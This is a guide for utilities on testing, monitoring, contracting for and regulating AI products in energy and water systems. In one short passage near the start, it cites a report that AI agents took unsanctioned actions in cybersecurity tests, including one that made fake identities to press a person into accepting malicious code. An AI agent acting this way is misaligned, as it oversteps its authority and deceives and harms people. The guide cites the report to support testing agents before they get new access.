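| New model version, instructions or settings | The fixed cases and the unseen past failures; the full trial if results get worse |
| A new AI feature | A trial of that feature, as for a new product |
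| A new tool, data source or permission for an agent | The attack tests and the tests of the safety envelope |
| New pumps, sensors or operating rules at the plant | A replay on data from after the change |
| The developer announces that it will retire the model | The full trial on the replacement, while the old model still runs |
| A monitoring limit is crossed | An investigation, then whichever tests bear on the cause |
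| A year with none of these | The fixed cases, a reconstruction drill and a switch-off drill |

New permissions need particular care because they let an agent do more damage even if the model is the same. Brager cites an August 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. Those were hacking tests, so the rate is weak evidence about maintenance work, but the findings are a good reason to test what an agent does with new access before granting it on a live system.

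### Monitoring for drift

Performance can also decline even when nobody has changed the product. Pipes age and customers' habits shift, so the data gradually becomes less like what the model learned from. This is called drift. CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that separates real changes from ordinary variation.

Suppose the burst detector averaged 2 false alarms a week in its trial. Some weeks will have more by chance, and the company needs to know how many should worry it. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 7 or more is

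1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5! + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.0045,

or about 0.5 percent. A trigger of 7 would therefore cause an unnecessary review only about once in four years. With a trigger of 5, this would happen about every 19 weeks, and staff might stop taking the reviews seriously.

A trigger that causes so few unnecessary reviews is also slow to detect a real change. If the true rate doubled to 4 false alarms a week, the chance of reaching 7 in a given week would still be only 11 percent, so the company might not notice for two months. It can add a second trigger of 16 false alarms in four weeks. The chance of reaching that is about 0.8 percent if the rate hasn't changed and 53 percent if it has doubled.

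An unusual lack of false alarms can also be a sign of trouble. If a system averages 2 false alarms a week, the chance of three weeks with none is about 0.25 percent. The model may have improved, but a data feed may also have stopped or someone may have raised the alarm threshold.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the trial. If it lasted ten weeks and produced 20 false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be 3 a week, and a trigger of 7 would then go off about every 30 weeks even if the product had not changed. Alarms also cluster. For example, one faulty sensor may cause seven in an afternoon. The company should count these as one event but still repair the sensor. Counting false alarms does not measure missed bursts, so the company should also investigate every burst that the detector failed to report.

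### Falling back to conventional control

Once a limit is crossed, someone has to decide whether to keep using the AI during the investigation. The operator should set thresholds for that decision before going live. Under the guidance, its safety and incident procedures should also include ways to bypass the AI. For the burst detector, the shift supervisor might be allowed to switch to the old fixed pressure alarms after two missed bursts in a month, without asking the vendor or a manager.

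An AI controller needs more preparation. The conventional controller that takes over has to start from the pump's current speed, because a sudden jump to a default speed could damage the pipes. The company should practice and time the switch on a quiet day, including once with the vendor's cloud disconnected.

The fallback also depends on staff being able to run equipment by hand. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to do this, and advise training them to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. A plant can test its staff's manual skills by running one shift a month without AI. The contract should state that switching AI off doesn't affect the warranty or support for the rest of the product.

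### What vendors object to

Vendors' comments on the federal clause show which terms they resist most. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's model. A contractors' coalition said its members can't stop a model's developer from having people review content, and can't force the developer to reveal the model's intermediate steps. Nvidia, by contrast, worried that the duties would fall on developers of downloadable models who never see the government's data.

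These are fair points about control, but if neither the vendor nor the model's developer accepts responsibility, the buyer carries all the risk. The vendor chose the model, and the buyer usually has no contract with the developer. A reasonable compromise is to require the vendor to do what it can: name the model, test each new version before using it, pass on the developer's notices within two days, and let the buyer end the contract if the developer makes a change the buyer can't accept.

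Vendors also object to the cost. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, asked for phased deadlines and a lighter compliance burden. Keeping an old version running for one customer can be expensive when a cloud service gives everyone the same version. A buyer could accept a shorter freeze, perhaps 60 days, if that is long enough to finish its tests. Buyers could also borrow from the June draft of the federal clause, which exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

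### Small utilities and joint purchasing

GSA narrowed its clause after two rounds of comments, even though it buys for the whole federal government. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes an industry group that still thought parts of the final version could keep technology companies out of the market. A water company with 5,000 customers has far less leverage, and a vendor may offer it only the standard terms.

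Small utilities that buy jointly can share costs and detect problems sooner. Ten utilities that each spend $40,000 a year are together a $400,000 customer, and they can share one lawyer and one set of tests. If each utility averages 2 false alarms a week, an alert set at 7 alarms a week has about a 0.5 percent chance of going off by accident. The group averages 20, and an alert set at 33 has about the same chance. If the rate doubles everywhere, the group has about an 88 percent chance of noticing within a week, compared with 11 percent for a single utility. As with pooled trial records, all ten must use the same version and definitions.

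Joint buying takes longer. A bad update can also affect every member at once, so members shouldn't all install an update on the same day. A utility that joins an existing contract gets terms and pass marks designed for someone else's plant, so it should still run its own replay.

A utility that has to negotiate alone should first ask for terms that are easy for the vendor to provide, such as a version number on every output, advance notice of updates and an off switch. It should also prefer a one-year contract without automatic renewal. If the vendor refuses even these terms, the utility can keep its old alarms running and use the AI only for advice that its staff can check.

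## What energy and water regulators and utilities have required

A regulator can order a utility to produce evidence about its AI, which gives the utility a strong reason to demand that evidence from its vendor. But so far, the binding rules that mention AI mostly require utilities to describe it. The binding rules that require checks are mostly about cybersecurity, and much of the rest is voluntary advice.

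### New York's order on utility AI

On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's gas, water and electric utilities to report how they use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that each utility must file "a complete inventory" of how it uses AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the reports are due twice a year and must state what kind of model each system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, by about 16 November.

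The commission's worries included hallucinations, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and it said the extent of AI use in the state's utilities was unclear. An inventory is a sensible first step, but it only describes AI use. Neither article mentions any requirement to submit test results, error rates or logs.

For example, an electricity company might describe its storm-outage tool like this: "Forecasts outages by district a day ahead. Classical machine learning makes the forecast, and generative AI writes the briefing. A dispatcher reviews each recommendation." All of this could be true even if the forecasts were useless. The company could provide evidence by adding one sentence to the entry: "On 31 of last winter's 40 storm days, the forecast was within 20 percent of the actual number of outages."

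The commission also plans to judge the utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The obvious candidates are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, neither of which measures how accurate a model is.

It may also be hard to tell whether an inventory is complete. The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set. This definition closely follows a 2020 federal law and is so broad that it could include a simple statistical forecast a utility has used for 20 years. Two utilities running the same software might therefore report different totals, with one listing five systems and the other 50.

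Reporting by New York's own agencies suggests that vague definitions can also lead to underreporting. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had publicly reported AI that could "directly impact the public". Some others may have had nothing to report, but the low number raised concerns that the state's guidelines were too ambiguous. The utility order avoids this particular problem because its questions cover all uses of AI in operations.

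The order binds utilities but not their vendors. If a vendor won't say whether a new feature relies on a language model, the utility can't complete its inventory. The utility's contract should require the vendor to supply this information and update it before each report. Even a small utility can make a good case for this clause, because it needs the information to comply with the order.

Buyers in other states can use the filings too. The commission publishes case documents online, except those it agrees to keep confidential. A water company in Ohio could search the inventories for a product it is considering, then ask the New York utilities that use it what they tested and what went wrong. National Grid, one of New York's largest utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

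The New York Public Service Commission is working on cybersecurity separately. In June 2025 it opened a proceeding on utilities' information technology and asked for comments on draft regulations, according to Hodgson Russ' *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps*. An AI software vendor may have to help its customers meet both sets of requirements.

### Arizona's inquiry and California's wildfire models

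Arizona began asking about utility AI six months before New York. On 24 March 2026, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened a docket, or official case file, on using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry into Potential Use* (2026) describes the docket as a first step in exploring how to integrate AI into the daily operation of plants and distribution systems, so the inquiry is partly about encouraging AI use.

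EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion piece that appears to come from a vendor, says the commission is "directing" electric, gas and larger water utilities to explain how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. In fact the commission only requested this information. The article is still useful as a list of what a utility might prepare before its own regulator asks:

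- a record of the data that trained each model and where it came from
- evidence that someone tested the system before use and monitors it now
- separation between the networks that run AI and those that control equipment
- a log of every retraining and update
- an inventory of all AI, including features inside vendors' products

EEPower argues that regulators need to know what a system does, what authority it has and how well it has performed, but not how its maker built it. A performance record is the right thing to ask for, but the article also treats "explainability layers", which are meant to show the inputs behind an output, as enough for accountability. The tests of explanations showed that these can name the wrong inputs, and an independent tester may need access to the model to detect the error.

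The article would also require every AI action that changes the state of the grid to trace back to a human decision or a "human-approved protocol". The second option could greatly weaken the rule. If a manager once approved a protocol to "isolate any line the model classifies as faulty", the model could disconnect lines all year without anyone reviewing its decisions. A utility that adopts this rule should state which lines the protocol covers, how many the system may disconnect at once, and when the approval expires.

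State commissions also have influence because they decide which costs a private utility can recover from its customers. Utilities usually earn a return on capital investments but not on running expenses, so they have a reason to prefer software they can install and own over a cloud subscription. EEPower proposes letting utilities treat AI deployment as an investment, and retraining and monitoring as recurring costs. A commission could also ask for trial results before letting a utility charge customers for a tool that is supposed to save them money.

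California requires its large electric utilities, including Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, to file plans for preventing wildfires. In its guidelines, the state asks them to document how they verify and validate the models that estimate where equipment could start a fire, some of which use machine learning. The plans are public, so other utilities can borrow the methods. But the plans cover only wildfires, and a utility's account of its own validation still needs checking.

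### What the North American grid rules demand

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards for the North American grid, and a violation can cost a utility more than $1 million a day. The two standards that matter most when a utility buys software are CIP-013, which covers supply chains, and CIP-010, which covers changes to a system's configuration. FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards* (2018) approved the first version of CIP-013, along with revisions to CIP-010.

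The standards apply to utilities, and only utilities can be fined under them, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Adopts Standards to Reduce Supply Chain Cyber Risk* (2018) explained. A vendor that calls its product "CIP-compliant" is therefore using the term loosely. The product may help a utility comply, but compliance depends on what the utility does.

Neither standard has requirements specific to AI. If a utility buys an AI product for a system they cover, they apply to it as they would to any other software:

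| Subject | What the standards require of the utility | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the software | Check that it came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it | Whether the model inside it works |
| Known flaws | Have a process for getting the vendor to disclose security vulnerabilities | Conditions in which the model gives bad advice |
| Incidents | Have a process for getting the vendor to report incidents that create a cybersecurity risk | A retraining that made the forecasts worse |
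| Changes | Authorize and record them, and check that security controls still work | Whether the outputs are still accurate |
| Remote access (under a related standard, CIP-005) | Know when a vendor is connected, and be able to cut the connection | What the vendor does with the data it has already collected |

For the most critical systems, CIP-010 also requires the utility to test a change before it goes live, to confirm that the change doesn't weaken security. Since the utility has to set up a test environment for this, it could also run its fixed cases and past failures there with little extra work.

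CIP-010-4, the version in force in late 2025, lists what a utility must record about each system, such as its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The list doesn't include model parameters, prompts or alarm thresholds. A utility should add these to its own records, because a vendor could replace a model file on the utility's server without changing the product's version number.

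CIP-013 also does little to help a utility whose vendor breaks its promises. NERC's *CIP-013-3* (2024), the final draft of a revised version, excludes contract terms and the vendor's adherence to them from the utility's duty to carry out its plan. An auditor checks that the utility has a plan and follows it, so a utility could pass with a contract that gives it no right to test the AI product or refuse an update.

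### Which AI products the standards miss

Many AI products fall outside CIP-013. It applies to grid computer systems that NERC classes as high or medium impact, along with the systems that control access to them. A computer counts as part of a grid system only if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that tells control-room staff how to reroute power in an emergency could easily meet that test. A model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead normally would not, even though bad predictions could eventually cause an outage.

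Some AI tools, such as an analytics server that reads data from a control system, are on the same protected network as a critical system without being part of it. NERC calls such devices protected cyber assets, and CIP-013 doesn't yet cover them. This is a serious gap for AI because vendors often install monitoring tools this way, and an attacker who took over one might be able to reach the control system.

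In Order No. 912, FERC (2025) told NERC to close this gap. NERC has until 18 March 2027 to submit new or revised standards. FERC must then approve them, and utilities usually get time to prepare, so the new duties will probably not apply until well after that date.

### The duty to check vendors' answers that FERC dropped

Order No. 912 could have helped buyers of AI much more if it had included a requirement that FERC proposed in September 2024. Utilities would have had to validate the completeness and accuracy of the information they receive from vendors before a purchase, so checking a vendor's answers to a questionnaire would have been a legal duty. FERC received 16 sets of comments, held a workshop in March 2025 that focused on this proposal, and then received seven more sets.

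In the final rule, FERC said the comments and the workshop had persuaded it to drop the requirement that utilities validate vendors' information, and it encourages them to do so voluntarily. A duty to check every answer would have been very hard to meet, since a buyer with only documents and a trial account can't confirm how a vendor trained its model or where its programmers work. But FERC could have required utilities to check a sample of the answers, which they can still choose to do.

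FERC kept most of its other proposals, including a maximum time between assessing a product's risks and installing it, repeated assessments during the contract, and a process for tracking and responding to each risk the utility finds. The time limit is especially useful for AI products because a tool that a utility assesses in January may run on a different model by the time engineers install it in November.

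FERC had also asked what should trigger a new assessment during a contract, and gave the acquisition of a supplier as an example. A utility could add a change of model developer to its own list of triggers without waiting for NERC to finish the standard.

None of these measures requires evidence that an AI model is accurate, and a NERC standard requiring such evidence would probably take years to develop. In March 2016, NERC posted for comment the request that led to the revised CIP-013, and it planned the final ballot for April 2024. NERC has published advice on AI more quickly, including a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, but utilities are not required to follow the white paper.

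### Britain's guidance and the rules for water

Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It encourages companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills. The guidance is voluntary and adds no new legal duties. Ofgem doesn't use it to approve products, so a claim that a product is "aligned with Ofgem guidance" is the vendor's own opinion.

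British energy companies have binding duties that affect AI indirectly. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the security of their systems, including any AI that the service depends on. Like the American standards, the regulations cover security and resilience, so they don't specify how accurate a demand forecast has to be.

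Water regulators mostly set limits on water quality and leave the choice of software to the utility. In the United States, the disinfectant level in water from rivers and lakes can't stay below 0.2 milligrams per liter for more than four hours at the point where the water enters the pipes. The yearly average for chlorine can't exceed 4 milligrams per liter. These limits are the same whether a person, a conventional controller or an AI model sets the dose.

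A water company can use the legal limits to test an AI product that controls chlorine. In shadow mode, it could use a water-quality model to estimate the chlorine level each recommended dose would have produced. It could also set stricter limits in the safety envelope, such as a minimum of 0.5 milligrams per liter, so that it has time to react before it breaks the law. The company should count how often the envelope or the staff corrected the AI's doses, because a good water-quality record is weaker evidence about the AI if many doses were corrected.

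US law also requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their operations every five years, including their "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", which clearly include AI controllers. But the utility only has to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has done the assessment, so the agency doesn't normally see the evidence. In 2023 the agency tried to add cybersecurity to the regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the plan that October after several states and two water associations sued.

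The New York and Arizona commissions include water companies in their inquiries, but neither generally regulates city-owned systems, which supply water to most Americans. Those systems will therefore usually have to decide for themselves what evidence to demand.

### What utilities have said about their own purchases

Utilities publicly disclose much more about what they use AI for than about how they tested it. Private utilities seldom have to publish their tenders or trial results. City- and state-owned utilities usually advertise large purchases, so their tenders are a better source of wording that buyers can copy. Testimony in rate cases can also help, because a private utility may have to explain why it bought a product.

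Public descriptions of how New York utilities use AI can be quite general. Con Edison told Walton that it uses AI to improve customer service, find possible equipment problems early and strengthen inspections and mapping. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help free up grid capacity for large customers. The GridCARE claim would be testable only if someone stated how many megawatts the system found and whether any line exceeded its limits after customers started using them.

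In September 2026, South Carolina's state-owned utility, Santee Cooper, announced a partnership with Google. It plans to use WeatherNext 2, an AI weather model, to forecast demand for power. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said this could help save "millions of dollars a year". According to Utility Dive, Wilson explained that a one-degree error can change demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a power shortfall in extreme weather can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power.

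Those figures are specific enough to check. To save $2 million a year on emergency power alone, the new forecasts would have to prevent at least 20 hours of shortage a year at the highest price. Santee Cooper could look up how many such hours it had in recent years and estimate how many a better forecast would have prevented. If there were only five such hours a year, most of the savings would have to come from somewhere else.

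The utility should also compare WeatherNext 2 with conventional forecasts separately at one, three and ten days ahead, because any improvement may depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. A Google director said that conventional forecasts do "a pretty good job" for 24 to 48 hours and then become much less accurate. WeatherNext 2 may therefore offer its largest improvement several days ahead, which would help a utility schedule fuel and repairs. Shortages on a freezing morning may depend more on the previous day's forecast.

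WeatherNext 2 gives probabilities, such as a 20 percent chance of frost, and a single day can't prove one wrong. The utility can instead count the frosts on 100 days when the model gave a 20 percent chance. There should be about 20. If the probability is right and the days are independent, fewer than 12 or more than 28 would occur only about 3 times in 100. Cold days come in groups, so the utility should use days from different weeks.

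Santee Cooper was less open about its AI agents. It said they would carry out multi-step processes autonomously while people remained responsible for managing risk, but declined to say which processes or how much the software cost. A utility may have security reasons to withhold such details, but outsiders can't tell whether an agent will sort invoices or schedule repairs at a power station, and those tasks would need very different tests.

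### When the buyer is also an investor

A large utility may have a financial interest in a product it uses, though other utilities often treat its use as evidence that the product works. In September 2026 Exelon, one of the largest US utility companies, announced that its climate investment fund had bought a minority stake in Continuum Industries. Continuum sells Optioneer, an AI-based tool for planning power lines, and Exelon's utilities are expected to use it.

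In an interview with ESG Dive, quoted in Utility Dive, an executive said the fund liked Continuum's growing market, its founders' expertise, and its customers and pipeline of projects. Those are normal reasons to invest, but they are weak evidence of how good Continuum's routes are. The fund typically invests $100,000 to $300,000 at first, a tiny sum for Exelon, so the stake may not affect Exelon's judgment much. Another utility should still ask for Exelon's test results before it treats the purchase as an independent recommendation.

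Continuum says it has used Optioneer to screen more than 420,000 miles of alternative routes and has helped developers find the "lowest-impact and fastest-to-permit solutions". The mileage measures only how much the company has used the tool. A buyer could test the impact claim by giving Optioneer the data that was available before ten of the buyer's own past projects, then comparing the homes and wetlands near each suggested route with those near the route the buyer's engineers chose. This test wouldn't work for the permit claim, because the buyer can't know how long permits would have taken for routes that were never built.

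Emerald AI, whose software helps data centers use less power when the grid is under strain, describes an arrangement that is easier to check. The utility and the data center agree in advance on how large a reduction the utility can request, how much notice it must give, how often it can ask and how long each reduction lasts. Emerald then reports whether the data center complied. The utility can compare that report with its own meter readings, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's figures.

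A drop in metered demand can overstate how much the software reduced it. Suppose a data center using 100 megawatts is asked to cut 20, and its metered demand falls to 80. If a large computing job was about to finish and would have lowered demand to 85 anyway, the software cut only 5 megawatts. The contract should therefore state how to estimate what the data center would have used without the request.

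### Grid operators' papers and the Idaho comparison

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes its own experience with AI. It lists uses of machine learning in grid operations and planning, and says the techniques have "proven their ability" to improve real-time decisions. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, so a vendor may well quote this, but the judgment covers a broad group of methods and isn't evidence that any particular product works.

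PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, was more cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) said the technology had enormous potential that would not be "fully realized overnight". Its lessons come from PJM's own experiments, so it is a useful source of questions to ask a vendor. AI has improved a great deal since then, so a buyer should be careful about using the paper to judge what current products can do.

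A utility can get an overview of what vendors offer from Idaho National Laboratory's (INL) comparison of grid software, which rates products by how closely they integrate AI. INL used two AI systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Energy Department's Joulix EnerGPT, to suggest vendors and products, and its experts then reviewed the list and added to it. A small or new vendor could still be missing, so a utility shouldn't reject a product just because it isn't listed.

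The laboratory gave third-party research no more weight than it gave vendors' own claims. It also collected the information only once, and products change quickly. But the tables cite a source for each capability, so a buyer can find the vendor's original statement and start to restate it.

Each rating suggests something to ask the vendor:

| Rating | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Traditional | Does the product really contain no AI, or does the vendor just not advertise it? |
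| Emerging | When will the feature arrive, and can we delay payment until it passes our trial? |
| Hybrid | Who makes the outside application, and who is responsible if it fails? |
| Native | Can we turn the AI off and keep using the rest of the product? |

INL has also developed Cognito, a framework that helps a utility judge whether it is ready for AI and where to use it. It starts from the consequences of using an AI system, which can help a utility with a small budget decide what to test first. For example, the utility should do most of its testing on a product whose wrong answer could leave a town without power, rather than one whose wrong answer would waste an hour of an engineer's time.

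## What EU law and nuclear and financial regulators require

EU law and the rules for nuclear operators and banks call for evidence that an AI system works, whereas energy and water regulators have mostly asked utilities to describe their AI, as New York did. Under EU law the vendor must produce most of that evidence, while nuclear operators and banks must themselves check the products they buy.

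### Which products the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include AI intended for use as "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Whether a product is high-risk therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger them.

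AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as efficiency, automation or convenience, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The vendor decides its product's intended purpose, so it could try to keep a burst detector from qualifying by describing it as a tool for saving water. The detector would still qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission explained its reading of the rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines won't be binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

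According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft also requires the buyer to be a "critical entity" for a system to count as high-risk, meaning an organization that its government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same burst detector could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. A critical entity can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its tender without revealing its status to vendors, and a small company could ask for the same thing.

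The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | An AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system | No example |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a likely outage |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
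| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to traffic | Analyzing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing center | Predicting network load |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart because in both, the AI detects something unusual and a person decides what to do. The Commission excludes the outage warning from the high-risk category because it is one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. But the Commission treats a system that detects overweight loads on bridges as high-risk even though staff can manage the bridges without it, and compares that system to an emergency button.

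The draft also predates the new definition. It excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to any harm is indirect, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. That exclusion may be harder to defend now that something counts as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous.

Judging by these examples, the water company's burst detector is probably high-risk, but its pump-failure model and the electricity company's storm-outage tool probably aren't. A model that sets chlorine doses could be high-risk under the second test if nothing else would stop a dangerous dose.

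A buyer can also make a product high-risk by using it in a new way. If a utility relies on an efficiency tool as a safety alarm, the utility may take on the legal duties of the "provider", the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market. The original vendor must then give the utility its documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, so the buyer should check the manual for this restriction.

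### What the vendor must do and what the buyer receives

The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of the training and test data, and write technical documentation. It must also test the product against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance. A buyer restating the vendor's claims would write similar metrics and thresholds, but here the vendor chooses them.

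The Act's requirements line up only partly with the four claims vendors usually make:

| Claim | What the vendor must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Nothing specific | Whether repeated runs agree |
| Traceable | Build in automatic logging of events | Which details each log entry must contain |
| Explainable | Give the buyer information that helps it interpret the outputs | Whether an explanation reflects what drove the output |
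| Robust | Make the system resilient to errors, faults and attacks | How much performance may fall |

Buyers receive instructions for use, which have to cover:

- the intended purpose, and conditions that could create risks
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the vendor found in testing, and anything known to affect them
- the input data the system needs
- how people can oversee it
- the hardware, maintenance and updates it needs
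- how to collect, store and interpret the logs

The instructions contain more information than most vendors volunteer, but the test results in them come from the vendor's own tests. The vendor writes the technical documentation behind those tests for the authorities, and the buyer has no general right to see it. Small vendors may provide this documentation in a simplified form. A utility that wants to read it should ask for it in the contract.

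The Act gives buyers some help when a vendor blames its supplier for missing information. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the vendor on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Since the Omnibus, breaking this duty can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

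Buyers also have duties. They must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control is suitable. They must monitor the system, stop using it if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a utility that has to reconstruct a January storm forecast in August.

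An incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure must be reported to the authorities within two days of the vendor, or in some cases the buyer, becoming aware of it. The usual limit for serious incidents is 15 days. A contract that gives the vendor a week to investigate before telling anyone would therefore conflict with the two-day limit and create problems for both sides.

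Some of the EU AI Act's best-known transparency rules don't apply to critical infrastructure. People affected by a decision involving a critical-infrastructure system can't demand an explanation from the system's user under the Act, as they can with many other high-risk systems. Vendors register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database, so buyers can't look them up there.

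### Why the CE mark is the vendor's own statement

A company puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets the EU laws that require the mark. For AI in critical infrastructure, the text of the EU AI Act does not provide for a check by an independent laboratory, though many buyers assume the mark means there was one. The European Commission's *Article 43* page reproduces the rule that vendors of these systems follow a procedure based on internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (an organization that a government has authorized to assess products).

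Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes how a vendor assesses its own product under the EU AI Act. The vendor confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the product meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

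The CE mark still has some value because the vendor has made a formal legal statement, and authorities can demand the file that supports it. But a water company can't infer from the mark that anyone outside the vendor has checked how many bursts the product detects.

A buyer can learn more from the declaration of conformity than from the mark. It should check three things:

- **Which laws it lists.** A device may carry a CE mark for its radio or electrical safety alone. The declaration should name Regulation 2024/1689, the AI Act.
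- **Which system it covers.** The name and version should match the product on offer.
- **Whether it names a notified body.** If one took part in the assessment, its number follows the CE mark. The buyer should then ask what it assessed, because it may have checked only the hardware.

A vendor that claims a notified body approved its burst detector under the critical infrastructure rules is almost certainly mistaken. The Omnibus lists the kinds of AI that notified bodies can seek authorization to assess. The list includes only biometric systems, such as face recognition, from the part of the Act that covers critical infrastructure. The vendor may have paid for a voluntary test instead. The Commission can later require outside assessment for critical infrastructure.

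AI built into certain regulated products follows a different route. If the AI is a safety component of a lift, a pressure vessel or a medical device, and the law on that product requires outside assessment, that assessment also covers the AI. Some manufacturers can still assess themselves if they apply the right harmonized standards. These European standards give a company a legal presumption of compliance once the EU has listed them in its Official Journal. The Omnibus moved machinery out of this group. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

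### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A vendor that advertises a burst detector as "compliant with the EU's high-risk rules" in December 2026 is describing preparations for future duties.

The delay was partly because the harmonized standards weren't ready. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on vendors' quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, that standard concerns how a company works, not how accurate its products are.

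The Omnibus also exempts many older products. If a vendor lawfully sells even one unit before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A detector that a water company buys in 2029 could be exempt from all of these duties because the vendor sold the first unit in November 2027.

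Products intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a city-owned utility should ask its lawyers whether it counts as a public authority. Other buyers can ask when the product was first sold and, if the exemption applies, write the documentation duties into the contract.

### How nuclear operators argue that a product is safe

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles but adds no legal requirements. The regulators want developers to consider how serious the consequences of an AI failure would be and how much the system does without human involvement. They also want developers to apply established nuclear engineering practice, plan for the people who will work with the AI, and manage the model throughout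 its life.

These principles build on rules for ordinary software and equipment, which already make the operator responsible for what it buys. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and expects the operator to argue in a safety case that the plant meets them. For computer-based safety systems, ONR expects two separate kinds of support:

- **Production excellence.** The operator shows that the developer designed, built and tested the system to a high standard.
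- **Independent confidence-building.** People independent of the developer examine and test the finished system.

The second leg matters because a careful developer can still make a mistake. An operator that bought an AI tool for such a role would need the vendor's records for the first leg, but couldn't use them for the second.

British nuclear operators use a shared questionnaire called EMPHASIS to assess "smart" instruments, such as pressure sensors that contain software. The manufacturer answers the questions, and the operators examine the evidence behind the answers. Several operators can use the same assessment, but each must still justify how it uses the instrument.

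US nuclear operators follow a process called commercial-grade dedication when they want to use an ordinary commercial product in a safety role. The operator or a specialist company lists the characteristics the product must have to do the job, then verifies each one. They can test the product, inspect the vendor's quality controls, watch the vendor make it, or use the product's performance record. For a digital device, the list includes how dependable its software is. Since 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted a functional-safety certificate from an accredited body as part of this evidence.

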